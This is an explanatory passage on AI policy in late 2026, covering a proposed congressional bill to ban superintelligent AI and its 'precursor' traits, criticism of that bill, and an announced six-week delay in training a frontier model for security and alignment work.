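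In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November the magazine Reason objected that the bill would criminalise existing AI, the opposite of Brooks's complaint in 2017 that there was nothing to regulate. The main difficulty is defining the "precursor" traits, because a narrow definition would let companies build most of a superintelligence before the law applied, and a broad one would cover products that millions of people already use.

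On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. The delay was a small version of the pause that Bostrom thought a leading developer might need but might be unable to take. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.
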